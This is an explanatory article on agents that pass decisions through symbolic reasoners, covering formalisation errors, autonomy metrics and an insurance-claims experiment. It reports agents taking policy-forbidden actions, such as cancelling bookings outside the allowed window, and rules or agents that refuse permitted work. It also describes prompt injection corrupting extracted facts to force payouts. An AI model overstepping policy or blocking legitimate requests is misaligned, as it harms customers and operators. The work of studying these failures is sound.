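# Autonomy and verifiability in agents that decide through a symbolic reasoner

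## How an agent's decision passes through a symbolic reasoner

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, chooses and carries out actions such as answering a customer, changing a booking or paying out money. In the simplest design, the model alone determines whether an action complies with the rules of the business. In some other designs, the model translates the written rules and the incoming case into formal logic, and a symbolic reasoner then derives the decision or checks the action the model proposes. A symbolic reasoner is a program, such as a theorem prover or a constraint solver, that derives conclusions from formal rules and facts by fixed inference steps. Researchers call the combination neuro-symbolic. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of agent designs, describes its appeal as a division of labour in which the model provides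 flexibility with language and deterministic components handle correctness and effects on the outside world.

Dividing the decision between a language model and a symbolic reasoner lets people check the reasoner's part. A language model can write out reasons for a decision, but nothing guarantees that the decision follows from them. A symbolic reasoner's derivation consists of small steps that another program, or a patient person, can verify. The translation has no such guarantee. If the model turns a written rule into the wrong formula, the reasoner will apply it without making a logical error. Designers can accept that risk and let the agent run unattended, or they can have people check the rules or the doubtful cases and give up some of the independence they built the agent for. How much autonomy they must give up for verifiability depends on how often translations fail and how well people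 catch the failures.

### One refund request, from policy to payment

Take an invented online shop whose agent handles refunds. The shop's policy contains the sentence "We refund goods returned unopened within 30 days." Before the agent meets any customer, a language model translates the sentence into a formal rule:

> Unopened(x) ∧ Days(x) ≤ 30 → Refund(x)

In plain words, the shop owes a refund for any item x that is unopened and was delivered no more than 30 days ago. (The sign ∧ means "and"; the arrow means "if ... then".) This step is called formalisation, and the stored set of rules it produces is called the knowledge base. Rules in working systems look much the same. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation for a product that checks text against a formal policy, includes a rule that makes full-time employees with more than 12 months of service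 eligible for parental leave: `(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`.

The refund formula already settles points that the English sentence leaves open. It counts the days from delivery, where another reader might count from purchase. And it covers only customers who qualify. Most people would take the sentence to mean that the shop refuses everybody else, and to capture that reading the knowledge base needs a refusal rule beside the grant rule:

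> ¬Unopened(x) ∨ Days(x) > 30 → ¬Refund(x)

Here ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The shop owes no refund if the item is opened or more than 30 days have passed.

Suppose a customer writes on 15 March that she does not want the kettle that arrived on 3 March and has not opened the box. The model turns her message and the delivery date in the shop's records into two formal facts, Unopened(kettle) and Days(kettle) = 12. This step is called case encoding, and the agent repeats it for every request. It is a narrower task than judging the request. In *ATA*, a design for agents that process insurance claims, Peer and Stabinger (2025) divide case encoding into two tasks. The model first finds the people and things that a claim mentions, then tests each predicate (a property or relation such as Unopened) against what the text states about them. They found that a small model without step-by-step reasoning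 was good enough for both.

Even so, the model needs a definition of the predicate, because our customer may have cut open the shipping carton but left the kettle's box sealed. Peer and Stabinger store a plain-language definition with each predicate, since contracts often redefine common words. An insurer may exclude cousins from "relatives", for instance. AWS calls such descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy.

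The reasoner receives the rules, the facts and the question of whether Refund(kettle) follows from them. It does, so the agent's ordinary software issues the payment, and the language model writes the customer a reply.

### What "follows" means

A conclusion follows from a set of rules and facts if it is true in every situation where all the rules and facts are true. Logicians call this relation entailment and write it K, F ⊨ G, where K is the knowledge base, F the facts of the case and G the conclusion.

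Solvers can't feasibly check every situation one by one, so they usually look for an exception. The common tool is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) defines this as a solver that determines whether a set of formulas is satisfiable, meaning that some interpretation makes them all true, given a background theory such as arithmetic. To prove that the shop owes the refund, the program adds the opposite claim, ¬Refund(kettle), to the rules and facts, and the solver checks whether they are all satisfiable together. The grant rule requires a refund if the kettle is unopened and 12 ≤ 30. Both conditions hold, so Refund(kettle) must be true, but the added claim makes it false. Since no interpretation can satisfy both, the solver returns "unsat", which proves that the shop owes the refund.

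The same test with Refund(kettle) added shows whether a refusal follows. Together the tests sort every case that the solver can finish:

| Facts about the kettle, delivered 12 days ago | Adding "no refund" | Adding "refund" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened | unsat | satisfiable | The refund follows |
| Opened | satisfiable | unsat | The refusal follows |
| Condition unknown | satisfiable | satisfiable | Neither follows |
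| Recorded as both unopened and opened | unsat | unsat | The facts contradict each other |

Contradictory records are a dangerous fault in the input because every conclusion follows from them. If the customer's message yields Unopened(kettle) and the warehouse's inspection yields ¬Unopened(kettle), no interpretation satisfies both facts. Refund and refusal then both follow, and an agent that tested only for a refund would pay it. AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* labels contradictions in the premises or the policy rules "impossible", separately from "valid", "invalid" and "satisfiable". Careless rule-writing can also cause contradictions. AWS warns against bare assertions, which are rules without an "if", because the solver treats them as true in all circumstances. For example, an unconditional rule that the employee is eligible for leave will contradict any case in which she is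 not.

Not every system runs both tests. Peer and Stabinger check only whether coverage follows and count every other claim as not covered, so a claim that the policy excludes gets the same answer as a claim with a missing fact. Designers choose whether missing information counts as a "no", which logicians call a closed reading, or leaves the question undecided, which they call an open reading. A solver can also run forever, because no procedure settles every question in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Peer and Stabinger guarantee that their solver stops by limiting their formulas to the finitely many individuals that a claim names.

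A reader who doubts a verdict can ask for more than the word "unsat". A proof sets out the inference steps. For the unopened kettle there are three: put the kettle in place of x in the grant rule, compare 12 with 30, draw the conclusion. An unsat core leaves out the steps and lists the rules and facts that produced the contradiction, here the grant rule, the two facts and the added ¬Refund(kettle). In a shop with eighty rules this is often the more useful document, since it leaves a reviewer one rule to compare with the written policy. (A core may still contain superfluous items; trimming it to an irreducible set costs the solver extra work.)

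When a proof fails, the solver can return a counterexample, which is a concrete situation where the rules and facts are all true but the conclusion is false. For the kettle whose condition is unknown, the counterexample might be "opened, 12 days, no refund". Anyone reading that can see what to ask the customer.

### What a proof leaves unchecked

Proofs, cores and counterexamples apply to the formulas, but the customer's claim rests on the written policy. In *SatLM*, an early system that paired a language model with a solver, the solver guarantees the answer only "with respect to the parsed specification" (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023). If the model translated "within 30 days" as Days(x) < 30, and wrote the refusal rule to match, the shop would wrongly refuse a refund to a customer who returned a sealed kettle on the thirtieth day, even though the proof behind the refusal was valid.

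The missing property is faithfulness, which means that a formula agrees in meaning with the text it translates. *FOL-Proof* (2026) formally defines a candidate formula as faithful if it is logically equivalent to at least one admissible interpretation of the original sentence. This standard is sensible, but a formula can meet it and still differ from what the writer meant. In the refund sentence, for example, counting from purchase and counting from delivery may both be admissible readings, though the shop meant only one.

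Some failures occur when every formula is correct but a necessary one is missing. In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) gave a theorem prover the rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. Asked whether Harry gained knowledge, the prover returned "Uncertain" because no formula stated that Harry is a person, the kind of fact a human reader supplies without noticing.

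How often translation goes wrong varies widely with the task. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) reports a manual audit of 50 reasoning steps that had passed an entailment check in Z3, a widely used SMT solver. Of the translations, 46 were faithful, three were stronger than the original claims, and one changed the meaning by treating a property as an individual. The sample is small and excludes steps that failed the check. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. They call specification the bottleneck of the whole field, though they rate the evidence for most of its principal claims as very uncertain.

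### From expert systems to language models as translators

The reasoner is the older half of the design. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued for programs that would use logic to reason about everyday matters, and engineers later built expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to the problems of one specialty. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, describe CYC, a very large store of logical knowledge compiled by experts, as a product of the same ambition. They also list what held the logical programme back: hardly any applications can be fully formalised, few assertions hold without exception, and pure logic handles images and other sensory data badly. Expert systems were also costly to build and maintain. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) describes such reasoners as faithful and transparent, and identifies the main obstacle as accurately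 translating problems from ambiguous ordinary language into symbolic form.

Language models offered a way past that obstacle from about 2023. Logic-LM, SatLM and LINC, all from that year, used a model to translate a problem into formulas and a solver to do the deduction. Logic-LM also fed the solver's error messages back to the model for repair, and LINC translated each problem ten times and took the majority result. Logic-LM reported an average gain of 18.4% over the same models reasoning step by step in prose, across five sets of logic problems. LINC's results were more mixed. With GPT-4, it correctly answered 98.3% of a sample of synthetic problems, which had many premises but fairly short sentences. On problems that experts had written in natural wording, it scored 72.5%, against 75.3% for GPT-4 reasoning in prose, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models behind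 these figures are long obsolete, but the results show that the difficulty had moved to translation, since deduction was nearly perfect once the sentences were easy to translate.

### Formalising the rules once, or anew for each problem

Each logic puzzle comes with its own premises, so the systems of 2023 translated rules and facts together for every problem. A refund policy stays the same from one customer to the next, so its rules can be translated once and reused. Peer and Stabinger have a large model formalise an insurer's terms and conditions once per document, with optional corrections by experts, and a small model then encodes each claim as it arrives. In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) take a similar approach to reviewing confidentiality agreements. They convert a company's negotiation guidelines into logical rules and a list of small factual questions. Language models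 answer the questions from the text of a contract, and a symbolic evaluator applies the rules to the answers. AWS's product also has users prepare the rules first. According to *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, they test a formal policy, save a version that cannot be altered, and only then attach it to a running application.

The main advantage of formalising rules in advance is that people can read and test them before any case depends on them. Peer and Stabinger object to formalising at run time because the model may invent a rule or write one that is trivially true while deciding a live case. But a mistake in a stored rule affects every case the rule covers. If the knowledge base contains Days(x) < 30 instead of Days(x) ≤ 30, the shop refuses every customer who comes on the thirtieth day, whereas a model that retranslated the policy for each request might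 get some of those cases right. The systematic error probably does more harm until it is corrected, but it is much easier to find, and a single correction fixes every later case.

Nobody can check the encoding of a case in advance in this way, because the message has not yet arrived. This limits Peer and Stabinger's claim that their design is immune to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to a model in the text it processes. An attacker cannot add a rule or change how the prover applies the rules but, as Peer and Stabinger acknowledge, may still be able to corrupt the facts. A single false fact, Unopened(kettle), is enough to complete the proof for a refund.

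### Deciding, vetoing, advising

In ATA and PolicyGuard, the symbolic reasoner makes the decision. The language model supplies facts, and the reasoner derives the verdict from those facts and the rules. Each decision therefore comes with a derivation, and the language model cannot overrule it.

A reasoner can instead veto actions that the language model chooses. The model runs the conversation and decides what to do, and a tool-call check, a deterministic test of each proposed action, runs before the action is carried out. In the shop, the model would decide to call the payment function, and the call would go through only if the rules allowed it. Winikoff, in *LLM-Symbolic Systems*, recommends this arrangement for airline customer service, where the work is largely conversation. He examined 50 runs of a Qwen3 model on a benchmark of simulated airline customers and found seven failures, several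 of which plainly breached the written policy. In one, the model cancelled a booking under a 24-hour rule even though more than 24 hours had passed, because it compared the dates and ignored the times. In another, it changed a basic economy ticket that the policy does not allow agents to change. A few lines of formal logic would have blocked both actions.

Winikoff's cases also mark the limit of a veto. In a further run the model failed to cancel a business-class booking that the passenger was entitled to cancel. There was no forbidden action to block, so a check on proposed actions would have had nothing to test. A reasoner that decides could have derived the entitlement, provided that the policy and the facts were encoded correctly. (Winikoff did not build such a checker; he inferred its value from the failures.)

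In the weakest role, formal rules only advise the language model. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) built *VERAFI*, an agent that answers questions about company accounts. They generate more than 80 formal rules, such as the definition of the current ratio as current assets divided by current liabilities, and place them in the language model's prompt as what they call soft constraints. No solver checks the answer. They say the prompt contains each rule in both logic and plain language, but their published algorithm and prompt template insert only the plain-language version. Adding the rules raised factual correctness from 90.4% to 94.7%, as judged by another language model on questions about four companies' filings. This is some evidence that reminding a model of accounting definitions helps it, but not that formal verification does, because none took place when the agent answered. A refund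 agent built this way would have the 30-day rule in its instructions and would probably follow it nearly always, but nothing would stop the payment if the model misapplied the rule.

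## What autonomy and verifiability mean here, and how each is measured

A shop can make its refund agent more autonomous by letting it settle more requests without a clerk, by spending fewer hours on the rules before launch, or by widening the range of requests it can handle. People call all three "autonomy", although a change that improves one can worsen another. "Verifiable" is also ambiguous, because someone can verify a proof without looking at the policy behind it.

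### Three measures of autonomy

The unattended share is the share of cases the system decides without a person taking part at run time. Preparation labour is the time people spend writing, correcting and testing the rules before deployment. Task range is the share of legitimate requests (those the written policy permits) that the agent can still complete, with a person's help if necessary.

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests a month, and its policy entitles 600 of those customers to a refund. The formal rules decide 700 requests, granting 450 and refusing 250. They leave 300 undecided, including some for gifts and for parcels the courier delivered late, and 150 of these customers are entitled to a refund. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the rules decide all 700 requests correctly and that clerks make no mistakes.

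| Design | Unattended share | Preparation labour | Legitimate refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk decides the undecided requests | 70% | 5 hours | 600 of 600 |
| The agent refuses the undecided requests | 100% | 5 hours | 450 of 600 |
| An expert adds rules, and a clerk decides the last 50 requests | 95% | 60 hours | 600 of 600 |

Changing the default rule from "ask" to "deny" raises the unattended share from 70% to 100%, but 150 customers lose their refunds. The expert's extra rules raise the share almost as much without any customer losing a refund, but they take 55 more hours of work. Choosing a design by its unattended share alone would therefore favor the one that treats customers worst.

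The share of work an agent does unattended depends on how the work is counted. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, includes a human intervention rate, which measures how often a supervisor has to step in, and a version that divides interventions by steps. If a clerk approves only the payment at the end of each five-step refund, the rate is 100% by case and 20% by step. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) divides mandatory human approvals by consequential decisions, on the grounds that systems with the same nominal level of autonomy can depend on people to very different degrees. For refunds, the rate by case is the better measure, since the customer has to wait for the clerk no matter how many steps the software completes on its own.

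Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, combine interventions and task range in one measure, TCR@k, which is the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k human interventions per task. At k = 0 it counts only tasks completed without intervention, and with no limit on k it is the ordinary completion rate. For the shop's 600 entitled customers, the design that asks and the design that denies both score 75% at k = 0. Allowing one intervention raises the score of the design that asks to 100% and leaves the other at 75%. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared defended agents at k = 0 with undefended agents that had, in effect, unlimited approvals, which made the defences appear to reduce task completion more than they did.

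Their experiments used a deterministic check on the origin of data, which stops untrusted text from steering consequential actions. A basic agent needed approval for every consequential action, but with the check it needed approval only for actions that failed the check. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks, this reduced the approvals on completed tasks from 48.2 to 32.4 for OpenAI's o3-mini model, without reducing task completion. A planner that also knew the security rules in advance completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 24.3% for the basic agent.

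Kolluri and colleagues did not ask people to approve actions in these experiments. They counted the actions that failed the check and assumed that a human would have approved them. They counted approvals only on completed tasks, so an agent can lower its total by failing tasks that need many approvals. They concede that their check can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks, because it does not catch a model's ordinary mistakes.

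The number of approvals is a poor measure of how much attention people give them. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes measuring the seconds people spend per authorised action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that if approvals are a formality, an agent's real autonomy is higher than its configuration suggests. It recommends recording how quickly reviewers approve and how often they reject. It also recommends that evaluators plant incorrect proposals to test whether reviewers notice them, and block those proposals before they take effect. If the shop's clerk approves all 300 doubtful requests without checking them, the shop reports an unattended share of 70%, but the real share is close to 100%.

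These run-time counts exclude preparation labour. The shop has to log that labour separately, in hours per policy document, and divide it among the cases that the rules will decide. Sixty hours divided among a year's 12,000 requests is 18 seconds per request, excluding any work to revise the policy.

### Three links between the policy and the verdict

Verifiability is the extent to which someone can check that a verdict is the one the written policy requires. That check has three links:

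- **Policy to rules:** the formal rules must agree with the written policy.
- **Case to facts:** the formal facts must agree with what happened.
- **Rules and facts to verdict:** the verdict must follow from the rules and facts.

The symbolic reasoner guarantees only that the verdict follows from the rules and facts, and only if the reasoner has no bugs.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) state the limits of the guarantee for a working system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Their monitor, FORGE, intercepts each action an agent proposes and evaluates it against rules in Datalog, a logic language whose evaluation always terminates on a finite set of facts. If the rules derive a denial, the action never runs. This guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts accurately describe the events. Palumbo and colleagues treat the correctness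 of the rules as the rule writer's separate responsibility.

To check the rules, they measure coverage and faithfulness separately. For coverage, their pipeline numbers every requirement in the policy and links each one to at least one rule, and each rule to a requirement. This exposes missing requirements and invented rules, but a rule can be linked to the right requirement and still misstate it. For faithfulness, a model translates each rule back into English without seeing the original sentence, then compares the result with the source.

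A much weaker test is whether the solver accepts the formula. As is usual, *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separately reports how many generated programs run and how many of those give the right answer. The faulty condition Days(x) < 30 runs, and it gives the right answer for every customer who doesn't come on the thirtieth day. Even a high score on final answers is therefore only indirect evidence that a rule is faithful.

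Researchers can isolate the step from case to facts by keeping the rules fixed and changing the model that extracts the facts. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) did this with rules that Claude Opus 4.7 had translated once. On 300 questions about airline baggage fees, the system found the exact fee every time when GPT-OSS-120B extracted the facts, but 61% of the time with the much smaller Granite-4.1 8B. Both runs used the same rules and solver, so the difference must come from the extracted facts.

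For the deduction there is no need to sample cases and estimate an error rate, because a program can check every proof.

### How errors in the links add up

Let M(x) be the verdict that the written policy, correctly read, requires for facts x, and let K(x) be the verdict that the stored rules produce for x. Let t be the true facts of a case and r the recorded facts. The system returns K(r), and the right verdict is M(t).

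A relevant rule error occurs when the stored rules disagree with the policy about the recorded facts, so that K(r) ≠ M(r). A relevant fact error occurs when the recorded facts lead the policy itself to a different verdict than the true ones, so that M(r) ≠ M(t). If neither occurs, then

> K(r) = M(r) = M(t)

and the verdict is right. Every wrong verdict therefore involves at least one of the two errors. Since the probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities,

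> Pr(wrong verdict) ≤ Pr(relevant rule error) + Pr(relevant fact error)

When relevant rule errors occur in 10% of cases and relevant fact errors in 5%, at most 15% of verdicts are wrong. A better solver would not lower this limit, and perfect case encoding would lower it only to 10%.

The actual rate may be lower because errors can cancel. Suppose a customer returns a kettle on day 31, the record says day 30, and the faulty rule requires fewer than 30 days. The shop refuses the refund, as the policy requires. When the only possible verdicts are yes and no, two relevant errors in the same case always cancel. The true rate then lies between 5%, if every fact error falls on a case that also has a rule error, and 15%, if the errors never coincide. If they were independent, it would be 14%. The 15% bound does not require independence, which designers have little reason to expect, since one vague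 sentence in the policy can mislead both whoever translates the rule and whoever encodes the case.

These percentages are shares of cases, not the share of rules that are wrong. One faulty rule out of eighty may affect every customer or none. For example, the condition Days(x) < 30 causes a relevant error only when the record shows exactly 30 days. The percentages are also averages over ordinary requests. A fraudster who discovers which wording makes the model record Unopened(kettle) can cause a fact error every time, so the shop's 5% doesn't apply to his requests.

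### Determinism, explanation and accuracy

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. This makes faults easier to reproduce, and Peer and Stabinger count it among the strengths of their insurance system, but a deterministic system can be consistently wrong. Nair and colleagues also tested their fixed rules on 300 income-tax questions. The system found the exact tax for 31% of them with each of the four models used to extract the facts. It still scored between 24% and 29% when the questions were longer, more distracting or in a different tone. When the same models had the tax rules in their prompt instead, they got at most 10% of the original questions right and none of the reworded ones. The logical system's identical score with all four models suggests that most of its errors came from the stored rules or the fixed software around them. Nair and colleagues acknowledge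 that some of their rule sets have gaps.

An explanation helps a person understand a verdict, whether or not the verdict follows from it. A proof with thousands of steps establishes the verdict, but no customer would read it.

Verifiability is whether anyone can establish that a particular verdict is right, while accuracy is how often the verdicts are right. Nair and colleagues' logical system added a derivation to each verdict on workplace conduct, but its accuracy of 93% to 97% was about the same as that of models that simply had the policy in their prompt. The rules were simple, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs, so nearly all the difficulty was in judging the facts.

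### A proven mistake and a universal refusal

If an agent applies the faulty Days(x) < 30 rules to every request on its own, with a valid proof each time, its unattended share is 100% and its deductions are flawless, but it is still wrong about sealed goods returned on the thirtieth day. Anyone could find the fault by comparing the rules with the policy, so the system is verifiable in a useful sense, but nobody has made that comparison. Dantas and colleagues call this danger false assurance, where a clean verdict on a wrong specification leads people to trust it. A supplier who reports only that every decision has a proof encourages this mistake.

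An agent that refuses everything scores even better on some measures. In the invented shop, it would need no clerk, make no improper payment and correctly refuse the 400 customers who are not entitled to a refund. *Toward a Science of Intent* defines a false-autonomy rate, the share of unauthorised actions that an agent carries out without asking, and an over-escalation rate, the share of episodes in which it asks unnecessarily. The refusing agent would score zero on both, the best possible result, because it neither acts nor asks. Its task range is also zero, so task range has to be reported alongside the other measures. Dantas and colleagues recommend the safe success rate, which credits an agent only for tasks it completes correctly without violating the safety requirements.

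Rules can come close to blocking every action without anyone intending it. Palumbo and colleagues translated an airline's policy into rules five times, revising each version until it agreed with a language-model judge on all the recorded decisions. They then ran each version five times on each of three new customer tasks. Success ranged from 67% to 100%, while a policy they had written by hand scored 100%. Seven of the eight failures were blocked cancellations on a single task. The translated rules required an accepted reason for every cancellation, or a confirmation in the customer's latest message. Under the written policy, the reason matters only when the customer's right to cancel depends on travel insurance.

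The recorded decisions could not have revealed the fault, because the judge classified all three attempted cancellations as forbidden, and a rule banning every cancellation would have given the same results. The judge and the translator also used the same underlying model, so they could share a misreading. Testing formal rules requires cases that the policy permits as well as cases that it forbids.

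### The L0–L5 scale

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, August 2026) proposed "verification autonomy levels" for systems that check the output of language models. A system's level depends on where the standard for the check comes from and on what a passing result guarantees.

| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | The language model itself | Nothing | A model reports that it has checked its answer |
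| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem's text or code | The output matches the rules | A format check |
| L2 | Independent evidence, such as a known correct answer or a measurement | The proposed answers are correct | Substituting a proposed root into an equation |
| L3 | A property encoded in a system that can always decide it | No answer is missing, for that property | Comparing an answer with the full set of solutions |
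| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | No violation is missed within the domain | The Rust compiler's check of memory safety |
| L5 | Any property whatever | Completeness everywhere | None; Yin argues that it is impossible |

The important boundary is between L2, which checks correctness, and L3, which checks completeness. In one of Yin's mathematical tests, the right answer was 0 and 2, but the system proposed only 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that it was a solution but could not reveal that 0 was missing. A solver that computed the whole solution set would have caught the omission. For the shop, correctness means paying only refunds that are due, and completeness means paying all of them. The agent that refuses every refund passes the correctness test because it makes no payments to check.

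Completeness at L3 and L4 holds only within a domain the designer declares in advance, such as polynomial equations up to the fourth degree. Claims about the open world reach L2 at best, because no formal system contains all the facts that bear on them. L5 fails partly because of Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding any non-trivial property of what programs do.

Yin applied the scale to 17 papers, reading six in full and only the abstracts of the other eleven. Twelve received a level or a range of levels. Of the other five, three proposed no verification method and two used "levels" to mean something else, such as the size of the passages checked or the severity of a risk. SelfCheck, in which a model regenerates its own reasoning steps and compares them, received L0. Safe, which checks each reasoning step with the proof assistant Lean, received L4 for the proof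 checker and L0 for the theorem statements, because a language model writes them.

The ratings are not yet well established. Four language-model raters who could not see Yin's answers agreed with one another fairly well (a kappa of 0.77 to 0.84, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed less with Yin (0.43 to 0.55), and no independent human raters have tried the scale.

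Despite its name, the scale doesn't measure any of the three kinds of autonomy above, so an L0 system may run without a person while an L4 system may need one for every case. It doesn't measure reliability either. On 20 mathematics problems, Yin's system of deterministic checks scored 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the language model without the checks scored 20 each time. A high level also doesn't show that someone encoded the right property. In the example of the shop that demands fewer than 30 days, someone encoded the wrong one.

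Yin's procedure gives each link in the refund agent's reasoning its own level. The deduction reaches at least L3. A delivery date from the courier's records is L2. The claim that the box is unopened is L0 if the only evidence for it is a language model's reading of the customer's message. Rules that a model translated and nobody checked are also L0. The claim that a refund follows from the agent's stored rules can therefore have a high level while the claim that the shop's policy requires the refund is L0. For this reason, Yin rates individual claims and components and gives mixed systems no overall level.

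## An experiment with automatic and expert-corrected rules for insurance claims

In October 2025, Peer and Stabinger tested how much ATA (Autonomous Trustworthy Agents), their system for insurance claims, improves when people correct its formal rules. On a set of travel claims, ATA reached the right verdict 72.94% of the time with rules written by a language model, and 87.17% of the time after Peer and Stabinger corrected those rules by hand. They kept the rest of the system the same, so the 14-point gain came from the corrections.

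### From the policy wording to a verdict

ATA starts from an insurer's terms and conditions, which were 20 to 50 pages long in the experiment. A large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translates them into many-sorted first-order logic, in which every individual belongs to a declared type, called a sort, such as Person or Trip. Each predicate accepts only certain sorts, so a predicate meaning "is the sister of" cannot be applied to a trip.

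The model first writes a vocabulary. It consists of the sorts, the predicates for the circumstances on which a claim depends, and the "goal" predicates for the possible outcomes. Every predicate comes with a plain-language definition, such as the policy's own list of close relatives. One goal, is_covered, is often enough, but a travel policy may need separate goals for cancelled trips and medical emergencies. The model then writes the rules, all in the same form:

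> ∀x₁, …, xₙ: (C₁ ∨ … ∨ Cₖ) → G

The sign ∀ means "for all". Each C is a group of conditions joined by "and", and meeting all the conditions in any one group is enough to establish the outcome G.

Peer (2025), in *Autonomous Trustworthy Agents (ATA)*, a set of slides for a talk, illustrates the method with a policy that covers claims "arising from or attributable to sickness or death" of the policyholder, a travelling companion or a close relative. Leaving death aside, a simplified version in ATA's form would be:

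> ∀p, r: Sick(p) ∨ (Companion(p, r) ∧ Sick(r)) ∨ (Relative(p, r) ∧ Sick(r)) → Covered(p)

In the claim on the slides, Alice and her brother Bob have booked a trip to Spain, and Bob has caught the flu. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, encodes the claim. It goes through the sorts one at a time and lists the individuals in each, identifying Alice and Bob as persons. It then goes through the predicates the same way and records Relative(Alice, Bob) and Sick(Bob). Asking about each sort and predicate separately takes more calls to the model, but an expert can redefine one predicate without changing the questions about the others.

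The solver Z3 then tests whether coverage follows from the rules and facts. It does, because the last group of conditions holds with Alice as p and Bob as r. (An insurer can also have ATA call in a reviewer whenever a proof relies on a sensitive predicate, such as one for serious injury.)

ATA rejects every claim that it cannot prove. If Alice had written that Bob was ill without mentioning that he is her brother, ATA would have rejected her claim.

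Exclusions are harder to formalise than this example suggests. The policy on the slides excludes travellers who could not go because they lost their passports. The simplified rule has no such exclusion and no condition about why the trip was cancelled, so it would cover Alice if she lost her passport while Bob happened to be ill. Adding the condition ¬LostPassport(p) would prevent this, but first-order logic leaves unstated facts undecided, so the solver could then prove that the policy covers Alice only if the facts included ¬LostPassport(Alice). Claimants rarely state such negative facts, so the encoding model would have to infer them from what the claimant leaves out. Whenever it failed to do so, ATA would refuse a valid claim.

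### Why the solver always stops

A solver can run forever if its formulas can keep naming new individuals. Given a function MotherOf, for example, it could put MotherOf(Alice) into a rule, then MotherOf(MotherOf(Alice)), and so on. ATA has no such functions, so its formulas can name only the individuals that the encoding model found in the claim. Logicians call this set of individuals the Herbrand universe.

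Alice's claim names two people, so a rule about two people has four instances: Alice with Alice, Alice with Bob, Bob with Alice and Bob with Bob. The solver replaces every rule with its instances, which gives it a finite list of statements such as Sick(Bob), each either true or false. In principle it could try every combination, so it always reaches an answer. This may take a long time, since a rule about three people has 8,000 instances in a claim that names 20 people, but travel claims rarely involve so many.

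The guarantee restricts what the rules can express. In the refund shop's rule, Days(x) is a function from an item to a number, so it does not fit ATA's format. The simplest substitute would be a yes-or-no predicate such as ReturnedInTime(x). The language model would then have to compare 12 days with 30, and the solver would only receive the result. Winikoff's airline agent made its mistake about the 24-hour rule in this kind of comparison.

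### Uncorrected rules against a model alone

Peer and Stabinger collected 130 travel claims, 240 electronics claims and 230 dental claims, each with the policy's terms and the correct outcome. They compared ATA with Gemini 2.5 Flash deciding the claims alone, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The comparison was fair to the reasoning version, because on the travel claims the model did as well when it set its own reasoning budget as with the best of the fixed budgets they tried, which went up to 25,000 tokens (word fragments).

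| Correct verdicts | Travel | Electronics | Dental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 50.98% | 60.67% | 76.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 65.88% | 73.13% | 91.50% |
| ATA with uncorrected rules | 72.94% | 74.00% | 88.64% |

ATA beat the model without reasoning by 12 to 22 points. It beat the model with reasoning on travel claims but lost to it on dental claims. It also led on electronics by 0.87 points, but that is about two claims in 240 and less than the standard deviation between the reasoning model's runs (1.9 points). Peer and Stabinger fairly describe the automatic version only as competitive with reasoning models.

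The comparison with Flash somewhat favors ATA, because the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ATA's rules. When Pro decided the travel claims by itself, it was right 76.50% of the time, more often than ATA with uncorrected rules. An insurer without time to correct the rules would have made fewer mistakes by sending every travel claim to Pro, though it would have had no derivations to support its decisions.

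It is unclear how many claims these percentages describe. ATA's score did not vary between runs, so it should correspond to a whole number of claims, but 72.94% of 130 is 94.8. The electronics and dental scores do not fit 240 and 230 claims either. Peer and Stabinger may have scored only part of the travel set, since 62 out of 85 is 72.94% and several of the other travel scores are also whole numbers out of 85. In that case, ATA's lead over Flash with reasoning was six claims. The reported standard deviations measure how much scores varied between runs on the same claims, not how much they would vary with other claims. For a score of 87%, the usual 95% margin is about 6 points either way with 130 claims and about 7 with 85.

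### What the corrections repaired

To correct the travel rules, Peer and Stabinger compared each rule in the policy with its formal version. They did not consult the test claims while doing so, which guards against repairing only the faults that the test would expose. They sorted what they found into three kinds of error:

| Repair | Example from Alice's policy (invented) | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
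| Add missing clauses | The lost-passport exclusion is absent | 4.71 points |
| Add missing predicates | No predicate expresses why the trip was cancelled | 4.82 points |
| Redefine ambiguous predicates | "Relative" lacks the policy's list of relatives | 4.70 points |

The solver would have worked despite these faults, so someone had to compare the rules with the policy to find them.

Repairs to the vocabulary (missing and ambiguous predicates) account for 9.52 of the 14.23 points. An earlier experiment also suggests that people help most with the vocabulary. In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models whether a short hospital policy covered nine claims. Five of the models were right 78% of the time when they answered directly. The models then translated the policy and the claims into Prolog, a logic programming language, without guidance.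 Six did worse this way, scoring between 41% and 73%, while the seventh, OpenAI's o1-preview, stayed at 89%.

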